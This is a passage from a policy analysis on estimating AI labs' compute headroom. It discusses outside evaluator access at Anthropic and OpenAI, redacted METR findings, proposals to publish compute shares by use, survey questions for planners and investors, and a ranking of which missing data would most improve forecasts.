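Outside evaluators have now seen some of the missing data. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes training compute in each domain, metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

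The public got almost none of these numbers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it could publish its verdict that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The verdict suggests that Anthropic had not sharply scaled up its training runs, but it does not include the size of any run.

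METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Future reports may contain more data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

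OpenAI's arrangements are less promising for this purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, and the access terms they and OpenAI have described do not mention the size of OpenAI's computing fleet or how it is divided among uses.

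METR will have the closest access to the data a forecaster wants. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can sample saved versions of the model, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR might be able to estimate the size of the run from these. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

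According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it, such as the size of a training run, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

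Transluce's pilot assessment with OpenAI runs for six weeks, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the ones that use the most compute. But it can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses, so if it asked for compute figures and OpenAI refused, the public would at least learn of the refusal.

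Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR in November that the programme fell far short of that. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Evaluators who are struggling to get what they need for safety work are unlikely to use their influence to ask for chip counts.

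### Publishing compute by use

Anthropic has published a few figures on how it divides its R&D compute. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs less compute than training, so the 6% does not measure its total effort on safety. A more basic gap for estimating headroom is that the figures don't show how much of the fleet goes to R&D, or how much of the R&D compute goes to the largest run.

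*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a fuller proposal. Each lab would log all its computing jobs, convert the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100e, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the share of compute used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a random sample of its non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety frameworks that labs publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then move to financial disclosures or regulation, where a false figure would carry real penalties.

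In one illustration, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 21% to customers, 8% to safeguards and other R&D, and 7% is idle. A lab with this split could increase its capabilities R&D compute by about a third if it stopped serving customers and used that compute for R&D instead. This headroom is a ratio, so a forecaster could calculate it from the percentages without knowing how many chips the lab has.

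Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, which would give labs a strong reason to cheat. A lab could run experiments on compute outside the audit, or label capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for that purpose but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Labs would have less reason to cheat if there were no slowdown to evade, so the basic method might be good enough for forecasting. The forecaster would also need the share of compute that went to the largest run.

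Labs have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed breakdown of training could show rivals which methods work, and a lab that revealed an urgent shortage of chips would probably pay more for them. These reasons are much weaker for a few broad shares. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and Anthropic's compute bill is public. Publishing the shares three to six months late would protect a lab's current plans and do little harm to the forecast, since shares usually change more slowly than totals.

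Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and the information behind it. That might get the training compute figures to legislators, but not necessarily to the public.

### Asking people how belief would change their spending

The most direct way to learn how a lab's plans depend on its beliefs about powerful AI is to ask the same people what the lab would do at two different probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon. Disclosures of chips or spending would not show this. In the questions below, powerful AI means a system that can do 90% of the tasks in computer-based professional jobs as well as an experienced professional, as judged by a panel chosen in advance.

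1. For staff who plan a lab's compute: "Suppose your board puts the probability of powerful AI by December 31, 2029 at 10%. How many gigawatts would the lab want running on December 31, 2028? How many if the board put it at 50%? Assume today's revenue forecasts, prices and rivals' plans."
2. For investors: "Suppose you put the probability of powerful AI by December 31, 2029 at 10%, and on June 30, 2027 the lab's revenue is a year behind plan. How many more dollars would you commit by December 31, 2027? How many at 50%?"
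3. For forecasters: "Suppose METR reports before July 1, 2027 that Anthropic is improving its models at least three times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. How many gigawatts will Anthropic have on December 31, 2027, by Epoch AI's estimate? How many if METR reports a lower figure?"

If a planner answers 8 GW at a 10% probability and 12 GW at 50%, the change in belief multiplies desired compute by 1.5, close to the 1.56 in Wachter and Wachter's formula for a 2.7-fold jump. The investors' question tests whether funders would stay through a bad year, which sets the limit in Amodei's argument. The forecasters' question uses a public event in place of belief, so somebody can check the answers later, but it would be void if METR published no estimate.

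The answers could be misleading. Planners might exaggerate to persuade chip suppliers to expand, or give low figures to avoid alarming regulators. Investors who hope to buy shares cheaply have a reason to sound reluctant. An evaluator could weaken these motives, though not remove them, by collecting the answers in private and publishing only the medians.

In a world where METR reports a threefold pace, Anthropic probably also has better products and more revenue, and its rivals are bidding for the same chips. Suppose forecasters expect 12 GW in that world and 8 GW otherwise, but also expect revenue to be 30% higher. If compute grows in proportion to revenue, belief accounts for a factor of only 1.15, not 1.5. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to apply the 1.5 to another lab, though not to someone who only wants to know how much compute Anthropic would have in that world.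 The planners' question is meant to avoid this problem by holding revenue and rivals fixed, but it is hard to imagine a board raising its odds fivefold when nothing else has happened.

People who agree on the probability may also disagree about what powerful AI would be worth, and Wachter and Wachter's formula is very sensitive to that value. Each survey should therefore ask how much yearly revenue the respondent expects powerful AI to bring the lab. Even with well-designed questions, the surveys can produce weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, its concerns about a staff survey included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the calibration of the answers. Sample size would be a serious problem here because only a few people at each lab decide how much compute to buy.

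Purchases could provide a check on what people say. Brinsa notes that METR saw the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees, so an evaluator who also had the dates of compute orders could compare the two. This would take patience. If orders typically vary by a factor of two for other reasons, and a strong model raises them 1.5-fold, the number of dates needed for the effect to be twice its standard error is

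$$n=\left(\frac{2\ln 2}{\ln 1.5}\right)^2\approx 12$$

At three such models a year, one lab would take four years to provide enough dates. Five labs could provide them in one year, but their strongest models often appear at about the same time, so the dates would not be fully independent.

### Which data to get first

The hypothetical 5 GW lab can be used to rank the missing data. The "range now" figures come from the uncertainties in the worked forecast, except the one for the split by use, which comes from the two estimates of inference's share at Anthropic. The "with better data" ranges are judgements about what an outsider could realistically learn.

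| Missing data | Forecast it would improve | Range now | With better data | Range shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest run, and how much of the fleet can train together | Headroom for the largest run | 2.5x–10x | 4x–6.3x | 2.6 |
| Effect of belief on desired compute | Fleet at the end of 2029 | 17–38 GW | 22–34 GW | 1.5 |
| Prices in long contracts | Fleet at the end of 2029 | 16–33 GW | 22–30 GW | 1.5 |
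| Customers' commitments, as a guide to revenue growth | Fleet at the end of 2029 | 13–38 GW | 17–38 GW | 1.3 |
| Chips that will come up for rent | Fleet in one year | 5.3–7.5 GW | 5.7–6.4 GW | 1.3 |
| Split by use | Headroom for R&D | 1.4x–1.7x | Close to a single value | 1.2 |
| Size of the fleet | Headroom for the largest run | 2.5x–10x | 2.6x–9.7x | 1.1 |

Details of the largest run rank first because outsiders know little about them and the lab could disclose them in one sentence. Knowing just the size of the run would narrow the range to between 3x and 8.4x. Belief that powerful AI is coming soon ranks above prices because the 38 GW supply limit hides part of its effect. Without that limit, the top of the range for belief would be about 51 GW.

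Uncertainty about revenue growth accounts for the widest range in the estimates of the 2029 fleet, but better data would not narrow it much. Nobody knows what customers will spend in 2029, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. Data on how labs split their compute between uses ranks low, even though that split is the subject of Dean and Larsen's proposal and of Anthropic's disclosures. It matters more for checking whether a lab has slowed its capabilities research than for estimating how much compute the lab could deploy.

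METR's work at OpenAI is the earliest chance to get the data at the top of the table, because METR will already be studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR's report included the share of OpenAI's fleet that the run used at its peak, forecasters would have a current figure for a run at a leading lab. Rivals would learn very little from that share about how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI would have only a weak case for redacting it.
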